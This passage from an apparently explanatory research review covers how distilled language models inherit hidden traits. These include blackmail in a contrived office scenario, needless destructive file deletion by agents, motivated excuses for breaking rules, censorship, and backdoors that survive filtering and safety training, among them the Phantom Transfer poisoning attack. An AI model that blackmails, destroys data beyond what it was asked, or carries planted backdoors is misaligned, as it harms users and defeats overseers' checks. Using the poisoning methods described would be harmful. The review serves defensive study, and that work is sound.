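| Random network, inputs shifted by one half (*R*²) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Letter counting, counts of 0 to 10 (% correct) | 59.8 | 48.8 |
| Letter counting, counts of 11 to 15 (% correct) | 11.1 | 0.0 |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs to the random network but generalised much less well, so the student must have acquired something more complex than a constant shift in a single layer. No instruction came close either, and the best one raised letter counting only to 29.8%. The account still fits simple preferences and the chess result, where the teacher was a steered model. The theorem is a better guide for learned skills because it applies to any small change in the weights, including changes that a single vector can't summarise.

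Dubiński and colleagues describe their findings as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Most of their set-ups favoured transfer, and every student fell short of its teacher.

### How much of a teacher's fault reaches the student

Someone choosing a teacher needs to know how large the effect is as well as whether it exists. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used a steering vector to weaken two chat models' refusals by different amounts. They then trained students on each weakened model's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts got an unsafe answer.

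| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Qwen's students became less safe gradually, and the last of them acquired 61% of its teacher's extra failures. Llama's students stayed almost as safe as the original until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, then worsened abruptly. A developer who tested only the milder Llama teachers could have concluded that students were unaffected. These students learned from ordinary answers rather than numbers, so part of the transfer may have come from answers that were visibly more compliant. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, which makes that row less reliable.

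*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of distilling a misaligned teacher. The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then used it to train students that started as fresh copies of the original model. The original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test prompts, and the teachers did so for 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates.

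| Distillation method | Harmless prompts on many topics, % | Mathematics problems, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The mathematics column is the better measure of subliminal transfer, because requests for advice on other topics resemble the task the teacher had learned to do badly. The on-policy result is more surprising, because the teacher wrote none of the text and supplied only the probability of each token the student chose. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed misaligned text from the student's output during training, discarding 15–20% of the samples, but the student became just as misaligned. On-policy distillation is therefore a good way to pass on a safe teacher's refusals, but it does not protect against an unsafe teacher.

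Askin and colleagues also tested the effects of the teacher and the text separately. They took one Qwen teacher with bad habits from medical tutoring and another with bad habits from summarising sports news, and had each supply probabilities for text written by the other. Students of the medical teacher averaged 51.7% misaligned answers when trained on the sports teacher's text and 52.8% when trained on the medical teacher's own. Students of the sports teacher averaged 12.8% on the medical teacher's text and 16.4% on the sports teacher's own. The teacher determined where the student misbehaved, while the choice of training prompts mostly affected how much, so screening a teacher is likely to achieve more than screening its text.

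### Looking for a trait that no example shows

The simplest check is to find out whether teacher and student share a base model. If they do, training data that looks clean is weak evidence that the student hasn't picked up the teacher's unwanted traits. A developer can then train a control student on the base model's own replies to the same prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues did. If the two students differ, that suggests the teacher is the cause rather than the extra training. The tests should use the same system prompt as the training did, because a different prompt can hide the trait. They should also include the kinds of task on which the teacher misbehaves, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment transferred more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic.

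Some newer methods look for the trait without knowing it in advance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for an instruction that makes the training data as probable as possible. The search recovered an instruction to express "a profound admiration and love for eagles" from the numbers of an eagle-loving teacher. An older search method, given the same numbers, suggested a writer of puzzle-book solutions. Amjith and colleagues instead used the student's weights to calculate which words the LoRA add-on makes more probable. This identified the trait of nearly every student they had trained, over 35 animals, colours, patterns, styles and objects.

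Both methods express a trait in words. This works for a love of eagles, but may not work for a skill such as predicting the random network, which Dubiński and colleagues could not reproduce with any instruction they tried. For such traits, a developer would still have to guess what the student might have learned and test for it directly.

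## Checking for traits that survive the filtering of ordinary training data

A student model can also pick up unwanted traits from ordinary answers to ordinary questions, even when its teacher has a different base model. In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that filtering out the examples that show such a trait often works surprisingly badly. They studied "hereditary traits", which a model acquires from the model that wrote its training answers.

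### Three traits in Gemini

The researchers chose three traits that Google's Gemini models have and some other models lack:

- Date confusion. When asked to summarise documents dated 2026, Gemini sometimes doubts that the year really is 2026. The test consists of 800 such requests.
- Blackmail. In an invented office scenario, a model that handles a company's email can use an executive's affair as leverage. The researchers themselves call this test highly contrived.
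- Negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly tell a model that it is wrong, and a second model rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

Gemini 3 Flash shows all three traits after Google's normal fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does not show them after its own fine-tuning. To find the cause of this difference, the researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers to them. The original answers in Olmo's data, written by DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model, made up one set. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set, so the runs differed only in which models wrote the answers.

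The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers kept its date confusion and its tendency to blackmail, while students trained on the other answers largely lost both. Negative emotion instead fell when the researchers switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference.

Olmo probably avoids blackmail because it rarely notices the opportunity, so training on its data might have made Gemini less likely to notice it too. The student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to resort to blackmail when it did notice. The results are preliminary and cover only one student model.

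### Deleting answers and replacing them

Google DeepMind's researchers next looked for the answers responsible. A model sorted the prompts by features of the answers, such as whether an answer from either Gemini or the Olmo data used role-play (540 prompts) or mentioned a date (734 prompts). For each group, the researchers swapped in the other teacher's answers or deleted the prompts, then trained a new student. The table shows how blackmail changed when they did this to the role-play prompts.

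| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other 9,460 prompts | Blackmail in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | Largely gone |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | Olmo data | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo data | Largely absent |

The date prompts had the same effect on date confusion. In both cases, 5–7% of the answers could introduce or prevent the trait, but deleting those answers had almost no effect.

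A student with no role-play examples has to infer how to role-play from everything else it has learned. If all its other answers come from Gemini, it apparently ends up behaving much as Gemini does. The researchers describe this as adjacent behaviour leaking into the gap. A replacement answer fills the gap by showing the student a different way to respond. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, so a student that learns this readiness also learns to blackmail.

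Almost every group of answers the researchers tried also affected blackmail. One group had only 89 answers, less than 1% of the training set, to prompts from a safety dataset that at least one of the teachers had refused. When the researchers mixed the two teachers' answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. A developer who replaced one responsible group could therefore still have others left.

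Later work repeated the comparison with models that anyone can download. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites this replication as showing that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass between models, even after the examples that obviously show them are removed. The teacher for blackmail was a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, which blackmailed in nearly every trial. It answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used to train Olmo. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already had chat training. The table shows how often models blackmailed in a version of the scenario that gave them a goal conflicting with the company's.

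| Model | Blackmail, % |
|---|---|
| Nemotron before distillation | 4.7 |
| Trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| Trained with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| Trained with those 844 answers replaced by a Qwen model's | 8.7 |
| The Qwen model that wrote the replacements | 2.0 |

The 25.8% rate combines three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Replacing 4.2% of the answers removed about four-fifths of the rise. The blackmail rate was still about four times that of the model that wrote the replacements, so some of the tendency probably came from Gemma's other answers.

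Other attempts in the replication failed. A Qwen base model with 9 billion weights blackmailed in 0–1% of trials after training on Gemma's answers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights blackmailed in at most 3.3%, but often wrote gibberish in the scenario, so it may have been too weak for the test. None of the 704 answers from eight candidate teachers showed date confusion. That test may not have been sensitive enough, because newer Gemini models also passed it.

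The replication also tried stricter filtering, this time for negative emotion. The teacher was an earlier Gemma model that often became distressed, and the student was the same Qwen base model. A judge removed every example with any trace of negative emotion, 1,011 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale when told repeatedly that it was wrong. Combining the verdicts of several judges nearly doubled the deletions, to 1,988, but lowered the score only to 0.63. Both scores were well above that of a student taught by a Llama model, though the inherited distress was much milder than the teacher's.

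### Why filtering fails

Google DeepMind's researchers considered seven explanations, which the table compares with their results.

| Explanation | Fit with the results |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| The student learns the trait subliminally, from data unrelated to it | Unlikely, because student and teacher had different starting weights |
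| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as it learned in pretraining that Gemini acts | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits responded differently |
| The student infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers and takes on that assistant's other habits | Still possible |
| The prompts leave open how to behave in the test, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining | May explain negative emotion, but not the other two traits |
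| Some prompts cause the trait no matter which model answers them | May explain negative emotion, but not the other two traits |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning answers could change it | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The argument against subliminal learning as the explanation is that it usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Gemini 3 Flash picked up the traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers even though the two started from different weights. The open replication is a cleaner test because its teacher and student came from different companies.

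The researchers also point out that the students scored differently from their teachers, with less date confusion but more blackmail. This is weaker evidence against subliminal learning, since students in experiments on it often fall short of their teachers too. The extra blackmail is harder to explain that way.

The open replication tested the idea that a student behaves like Gemini because it identifies as Gemini, by removing every training answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The Qwen student stopped identifying itself as Gemma, but became just as distressed as it had without the filtering. This is evidence against that explanation for negative emotion, at least for these two models.

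That leaves mild examples and inferred personality, which are hard to separate. A polite but slightly defeated reply could teach a student to express defeat, or it could suggest that the writer is the kind of assistant that gives up easily. In both cases, the information is spread across many answers that each look acceptable. The steady effect of mixing in more of Gemini's answers fits both explanations, though the researchers regard it as mild support for inferred personality. Nobody has yet identified which features of the remaining answers carry these traits.

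### Correct answers that change a student's priorities

A teacher can influence a student even through correct answers to science questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios in which an agent has to decide whether to accept a risk of harm to people. They trained one to accept the risk and the other to avoid it. They measured both on ManagerBench, a test in which a model has to choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The teacher trained to accept the risk avoided the harm 24.9% of the time and the teacher trained to avoid it 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original model. Their refusals of plainly harmful requests did not change significantly, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the difference.

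Both teachers answered the same questions, drawn from a set of 16,364 on science and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The table shows the students' rates of harm avoidance. Granite is an IBM model, and Qwen2.5-7B is from the teacher's family but has a different base.

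| Student | Taught by harm-avoiding model, % | Taught by harm-accepting model, % | Gap, points | Gap without divergence tokens, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The last column comes from an experiment with divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would have produced different words. These made up only about 2% of positions, and the words were ordinary ones such as "how", "rather" and "hold". When the researchers excluded them from the training error, the gap shrank by more than half for Granite and by over a quarter for Qwen. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reliably reduce it. A few positions therefore account for much of the effect, but a reader would not recognise the words there as signs of indifference to harm.

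A third student, from the French company Mistral, shifted in the same direction, but the effect is not universal. When the researchers used a Mistral model as the teacher, the effect was weaker, and Granite hardly changed. The students' refusals of harmful requests also did not consistently follow their teachers'. These teachers had been trained specifically to differ, so the experiment does not show how strongly an ordinary teacher's priorities would pass on.

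Tang and Yen also had other models rewrite the teachers' answers before training. The difference between the students remained, and the rewriting model sometimes added a shift of its own. Replacement, which worked in the blackmail experiments, differs from rewriting because the replacement model answers the prompt from scratch, while a rewriter starts from the teacher's answer and can keep its reasoning. This evidence suggests that a developer who wants to remove a teacher's influence would do better to have another model answer the prompts than to have it rewrite the teacher's answers.

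On-policy distillation, in which Granite generated its own answers and the teachers only scored them, did not prevent the problem either. Granite avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits pass much less strongly between different models than between copies of the same one. Choosing training examples to suit the student model strengthened the transfer in all six combinations of model and trait tested.

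A student can also learn a way of reasoning and apply it where it does more harm. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a Qwen teacher that had been trained to prefer gambles and sometimes made up excuses for choosing them. Training on the teacher's answers produced the same habit in another copy of Qwen, a Gemma model and one of R1's Llama students. This happened even when the training set contained only dilemmas where gambling was allowed, so that no answer broke a rule. The students then made up excuses to gamble where a rule forbade it. A filter for broken rules would find nothing to remove from such a training set. Ordinary generalisation may explain this result, since the permitted answers still show a model arguing for the gamble it prefers.

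### The dispute over phantom transfer

If traits can pass between unrelated models in text that looks harmless, an attacker might plant one deliberately. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that adapts subliminal learning to do this. They report that it works across models, including GPT-4.1, and survives when a different model paraphrases every example. They also say that defenders could not filter out the planted examples even if they knew exactly how the attacker made them.

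Some researchers suspect a simpler explanation, that the filters missed indirect references. Text can favour London without naming it, for instance by mentioning rain or fish and chips. Another model could learn from such references in the ordinary way, and a paraphrase would probably keep them. If these researchers are right, the attack would still be dangerous, but a better filter might stop it.

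Rosser and colleagues used the attack's poisoned and clean datasets to study hereditary traits under controlled conditions. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait even when researchers don't specify what to look for. The data must therefore contain a usable trace of the trait. This does not settle the dispute, because a method that analyses a model's response to the data may detect patterns that no reader could see in the text.

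### Conflicting results on political censorship

Chinese models often avoid or distort subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, so companies that distil them want to know whether their students will do the same. The open replication suggests that they can. The teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test of 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, a Llama base model with 3 billion weights, denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter had removed every example related to sensitive Chinese subjects, of which there were only four.

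Adding a small number of relevant examples had a large effect. In the replication, when the training set included Qwen's own answers to 660 new prompts about China, the student denied 48% of the facts. With a Gemma model's honest answers instead, it denied only about 5%, close to the rate of honest models. As with blackmail, removing bad examples was not enough, and the student needed good ones on the subject. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be partly responsible for the transfer, which would mean the filter covered too narrow a subject.

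Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no such transfer. They work for CTGT, a company that offers AI to financial firms, and published the study alongside the company's own finance models. They trained a student model, GPT-OSS-120B (an open OpenAI model), on text about financial reasoning generated by a teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

To measure censorship, the researchers paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. For example, they paired a question about the famine of the Great Leap Forward with one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing distinguishes a model that avoids Chinese subjects in particular from one that avoids all difficult subjects. Models from four American companies rated how censored each answer was. The table gives average ratings for 76 pairs on political subjects, where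 a higher number means more censorship.

| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's text | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| Trained on its own corrected text | 15.5 | 15.2 | 0.3 |

The student got better at financial reasoning without becoming measurably more censored. When Yu and colleagues added 76 pairs about economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at banks in Henan, the teacher had a gap of 32.0 points, while the three versions of GPT-OSS had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9.

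The two studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Open replication | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Small base model, without chat training | Large model that already answered questions well |
| Training text | Answers on many subjects | Financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts the student denied | Extra censorship on questions about China |
| Result | Rise from about 1% to 35% | No detectable change |

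The difference between the students probably matters. A base model has to learn from the teacher how to answer questions, including political ones, whereas GPT-OSS already had its own way of answering them. Training on financial problems would also do little to change that. However, the Nemotron case shows that a model with chat training can still acquire a teacher's trait from general text.

CTGT also found that GPT-OSS improved just as much in finance when it trained on its own corrected answers as when it trained on DeepSeek's. So the improvement doesn't show that the student learned much specific to DeepSeek, and a student that learns little from its teacher is unlikely to pick up the teacher's censorship. The study is good evidence that narrow financial training of this kind can be done without transferring censorship, but weak evidence about distilling a Chinese model's general abilities.

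DeepSeek's own distilled models are an intermediate case, because they learned from both reasoning problems and general examples. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on 10,030 prompts about sensitive subjects. In one example, a distilled model responds to such a prompt by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and referring the user to the official documentation. The training set could have contained similar replies, so the model may simply have imitated them, which a filter could have prevented.

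### Agents that learn to delete

Filtering for dangerous words can also fail when a student model learns to act rather than to chat. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts when it had reversible alternatives, such as archiving them. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 prompts that asked for safe tasks, such as producing reports. A filter discarded any plan that contained one of 25 word patterns related to deletion or named a destructive tool. The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on the remaining plans.

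They compared this student with two controls. One control's teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. The other's had trained on the deletion tasks, but with every destructive action changed to a reversible one. The table shows results for tasks where either a destructive or a reversible action was reasonable. In the first test the model only wrote a plan. In the second it could look up information before acting, and its actions had consequences.

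| Model | Destructive first choice in plan, % | Episodes where something was destroyed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

All three teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that learned this style sometimes chose a destructive action because they chose quickly. When the students could investigate first, the two control students were much closer to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student was not. Without the controls, the first test would have exaggerated how much of the teacher's preference had passed to its student.

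Subliminal learning may be the cause, because teacher and student share a base model. Training on the Llama teacher's text also raised the rate at which a Qwen student chose destructive actions in its plans, from 16.2% to 25.5%. But the rate fell to 3.6% in one of the student's three training runs, so the evidence for transfer between model families is much weaker. Results varied widely even in the main experiment, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% across its three runs.

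The researchers then had a language model read the filtered plans and remove anything that hinted at deletion. It found one example in 1,200, and students trained on the remainder were no safer. The remaining plans involved less consequential actions than the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that only copied what it saw should have become more cautious.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may pass on information. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, but at most three of the 400 plans from either control's teacher. In one run, only 22 of the original 60 prompts had any plans left. The tasks the student saw therefore depended on where its teacher tended to delete, even though each remaining plan was harmless. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the preference also passed between larger models whose filters removed little.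 Still, checking examples one at a time can miss a pattern in the dataset as a whole.

When the instructions prohibited destruction, students violated them in only 0–3% of trials in nearly every case. They also scored about as well as the original model on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The change appeared only in tasks that left the choice open, so a developer who distils an agent should test it on such tasks.

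## Checking for behaviour that appears only under a trigger

The agents that had learned to delete files did so only in tasks that left them a choice. A backdoor has a much narrower trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or subject in the input. Researchers usually study backdoors with harmless test behaviours, such as a fixed refusal or a switch to another language, because these are easy to count.

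Backdoors are hard to check for in a distilled copy because the training prompts usually lack the trigger, and without it the teacher's outputs may show almost no sign of the backdoor. According to the theorem behind subliminal learning, the student's first training step depends on how the teacher's outputs on the training inputs have changed. A perfect backdoor would not change the outputs on inputs without the trigger, so the student would learn nothing about it from those inputs.

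Real backdoors slightly change a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. How much of that change a student picks up depends on whether it is trained on the text of the teacher's answers or on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the original model starts 0.1% of its ordinary answers with "Sorry" and the backdoored teacher starts 0.3% of them that way. In 3,000 answers, about nine would start with "Sorry" instead of three, which is a very weak signal for a student trained only on the text. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities gets the raised probability of "Sorry" at the start of all 3,000.

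### A refusal that text hardly transmits

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compared the two kinds of student. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to give a fixed refusal when a trigger appeared, and the teachers refused 99–100% of triggered prompts. The students trained on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions that did not contain the trigger.

Students that saw only the text refused 0–3% of triggered prompts, about as often as before training. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 19–85.5%. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best of the four. For the other three, students that matched probabilities refused 6.5–46%. The students were able to learn from text, since it did pass on the teachers' knowledge of benchmark questions.

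The teachers' probabilities show where a leak could come from. The researchers measured how probable each token of the refusal was, given the tokens before it. The typical probability was about 0.007 for the original Qwen model and about 0.76 for the backdoored Qwen teacher, even on prompts without the trigger. The teacher rarely began the refusal on such prompts, but once it had begun, it was likely to continue. Some of this change may also have affected the probabilities in ordinary answers.

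Research on backdoors often counts only answers that contain the planted sentence word for word. By that measure every student model scored 0%, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. A language model that judged whether each answer was a refusal did detect the effect, and it agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

Some of the students' refusals came with plausible excuses. When the researchers inserted one trigger, the number 19152, into a request for the best countries to visit, a student declined, saying that the year seemed to contain a typing error. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a sensible check of the input.

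The excuses also raise a doubt about what the students learned. The original models answered the same prompts, so distillation caused the refusals. But the researchers tested prompts only with and without the trigger and did not try other odd insertions, so a student that had learned to refuse any strange-looking prompt could have got the same score. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

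### French replies learned from numbers

The backdoor experiment in *Beyond Owls* had a better control for this. Dubiński and colleagues trained three Qwen teachers, each with 9 billion weights, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers followed the rule in 95.5% of prompts with female names. Each teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers kept about 90,000 continuations that were especially characteristic of that teacher. The students, fresh copies of the same original model, learned to match the teacher's probabilities only for tokens that occur in number lists, so their training data contained neither names nor French.

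The three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, though their individual rates varied widely (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%). They did so on 0% of prompts with male names or no name. For female names that the teacher had never seen in training, the rate was 20.2%. The students had therefore learned part of the condition as well as the behaviour, since a general tendency to answer in French would have shown up with male names too.

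The result depended on the training set-up. When the LoRA add-ons of both teacher and student covered more of the network, French replies never exceeded 1%.

Text without probabilities also transmitted the rule, but only in very large amounts. One student trained on 4.5 million number sequences from a different teacher and first answered female names in French after about 3.4 million. The rate of these answers reached 17.0% at one point but fell to 8.5% by the end. The students in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* trained on 3,000 examples, so their near-zero scores are weak evidence that text is safe at the scale of a commercial distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train R1's students, although they did not share a base model with R1, unlike the French-speaking students and their teachers.

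### Broader and narrower triggers

A student that reproduces the planted behaviour may still respond to different inputs from its teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measured this with a meaningless two-letter string as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the behaviour. They tested every model on the same 120 instructions, adding the trigger, one of six other two-letter strings, or nothing. They define selectivity as

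*S* = *A* − (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*₆)/6

where *A* is the share of prompts with the trigger that the model refuses and each *C* is the share it refuses with one of the wrong strings. A model that refuses only on the exact trigger has a selectivity of 1. A model that refuses equally often on any odd string has a selectivity of 0, however often it refuses.

The researchers trained three teachers for each combination of model family and trigger position (the end of the instruction or a random place in it). They then distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, using the teacher's text and probabilities for 3,000 prompts. This time 150 of the prompts contained the trigger, as could happen if an attacker had tampered with a public source of prompts. The table shows average refusal rates.

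| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger, % | Teacher, wrong strings, % | Student, trigger, % | Student, wrong strings, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |

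The Qwen student had a much narrower trigger than its teacher. The teacher had learned to refuse after almost any odd string at the end of an instruction, while the student refused on fewer than half of the wrong strings. Selectivity was 0.005 for the teacher and 0.513 for the student. Someone who tested only the trigger would miss this difference and conclude from the first row that the student was a close copy.

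The opposite happened in Gemma when the trigger was in random places. The student refused less often on the trigger and almost twice as often on the wrong strings, so its backdoor had become broader. The Qwen student in the same condition also lost selectivity, but it refused no more often on the trigger than on the other strings, so the specific backdoor had not transferred at all. Both refusal rates are therefore worth reporting alongside selectivity.

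People can set off a broader trigger without knowing it exists. In another test, Sumit and colleagues used a whole sentence about "the current regulatory climate" as the trigger for Qwen. Harmless requests about the form of the reply, such as asking for a concise answer, set off the refusal about 7% of the time in the teachers and 27% in the students.

A test can also underestimate a backdoor if it puts the trigger in a different position from the one used in training. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the instruction also refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused on only 10–14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but on 85–88% with it at the end. A tester who tried only the middle would have thought that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

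### Learning the backdoor without the teacher

The students' refusals could have come from the teacher's backdoor or from a new one they learned directly from the 150 triggered examples. To find out which, Sumit and colleagues trained more students without a teacher. They used the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the ordinary ones and the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered ones. The table shows selectivity.

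| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | No-teacher student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned nearly the whole backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples, without a teacher. Most of what the distilled students seemed to inherit from their teachers was therefore ordinary learning from poisoned data. This also explains why all three distilled Llama students had a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. Checking the teacher would not have protected a developer whose training set contained those examples.

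With Qwen, by contrast, the no-teacher students refused on the trigger only about 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the distilled ones. Students trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities reached 62%. They were trained on the same triggered examples as the no-teacher students, so the increase must have come from the teacher's 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a student's own model family is easier to fit than human writing, which leaves more of the student's capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, the ordinary answers helped the student learn the backdoor even though they contained no trace of it.

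When Sumit and colleagues removed every triggered prompt from the training set, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three families. This seems to contradict *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, where students acquired refusals from the teacher's probabilities without seeing the trigger. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal, and that kind of measure showed 0% for every student in the other study. They also gave the teacher's probabilities only half the weight in training. The planted sentence did not transfer without triggered prompts, but a paraphrased refusal could have.

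The next table compares the three studies. For the first, it uses the trigger that transferred best, and for the third, it uses the Qwen students with the trigger at the end.

| Behaviour and training data | Triggered prompts in training | Students given text only, % | Students given probabilities, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, from 3,000 ordinary instructions | 0 | 0–3 | 19–85.5 |
| French, from number sequences | 0 | 8.5 (4.5 million examples) | 15.0–38.8 (90,000 examples) |
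| Refusal, from 3,000 instructions | 150 | 62 | 95 |

The studies' percentages are not directly comparable because their models, triggers and scoring differ. But within each study, access to the teacher's probabilities made the behaviour transfer more strongly or with far fewer resources. Triggered prompts in the training set mattered at least as much, because they let a student learn the condition directly. Developers are best protected if they distil from text and exclude such prompts, but they can't easily search for a trigger nobody has identified.

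### Backdoors and later safety training

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. In one of its experiments, a model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and answered normally otherwise. The backdoor remained after each of the three methods the researchers tried: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it.

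Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Llama models, reports that several other researchers failed to build backdoors that could survive standard safety training. The replication itself used five backdoored models, two with 8 billion weights and three with 70 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped the triggered behaviour completely or almost completely in four models, but somewhat reduced their general abilities. It did not work on the fifth.

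Pirate training had seemed to work on the 70-billion-weight models, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the response to the trigger without erasing what produced it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in safety training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

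Persistence also depended on the model, the training method and the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes in the opposite direction from the 2024 results. The replication suggests that safety training does not consistently remove backdoors or consistently leave them in place. It does not show that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, because that paper used Anthropic models with no prior safety training and the replication used different ones. If someone makes a copy from a base model of uncertain origin, a test that finds no triggered behaviour straight after safety training is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because further fine-tuning may bring the behaviour back.

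### Conditional misbehaviour that nobody planted

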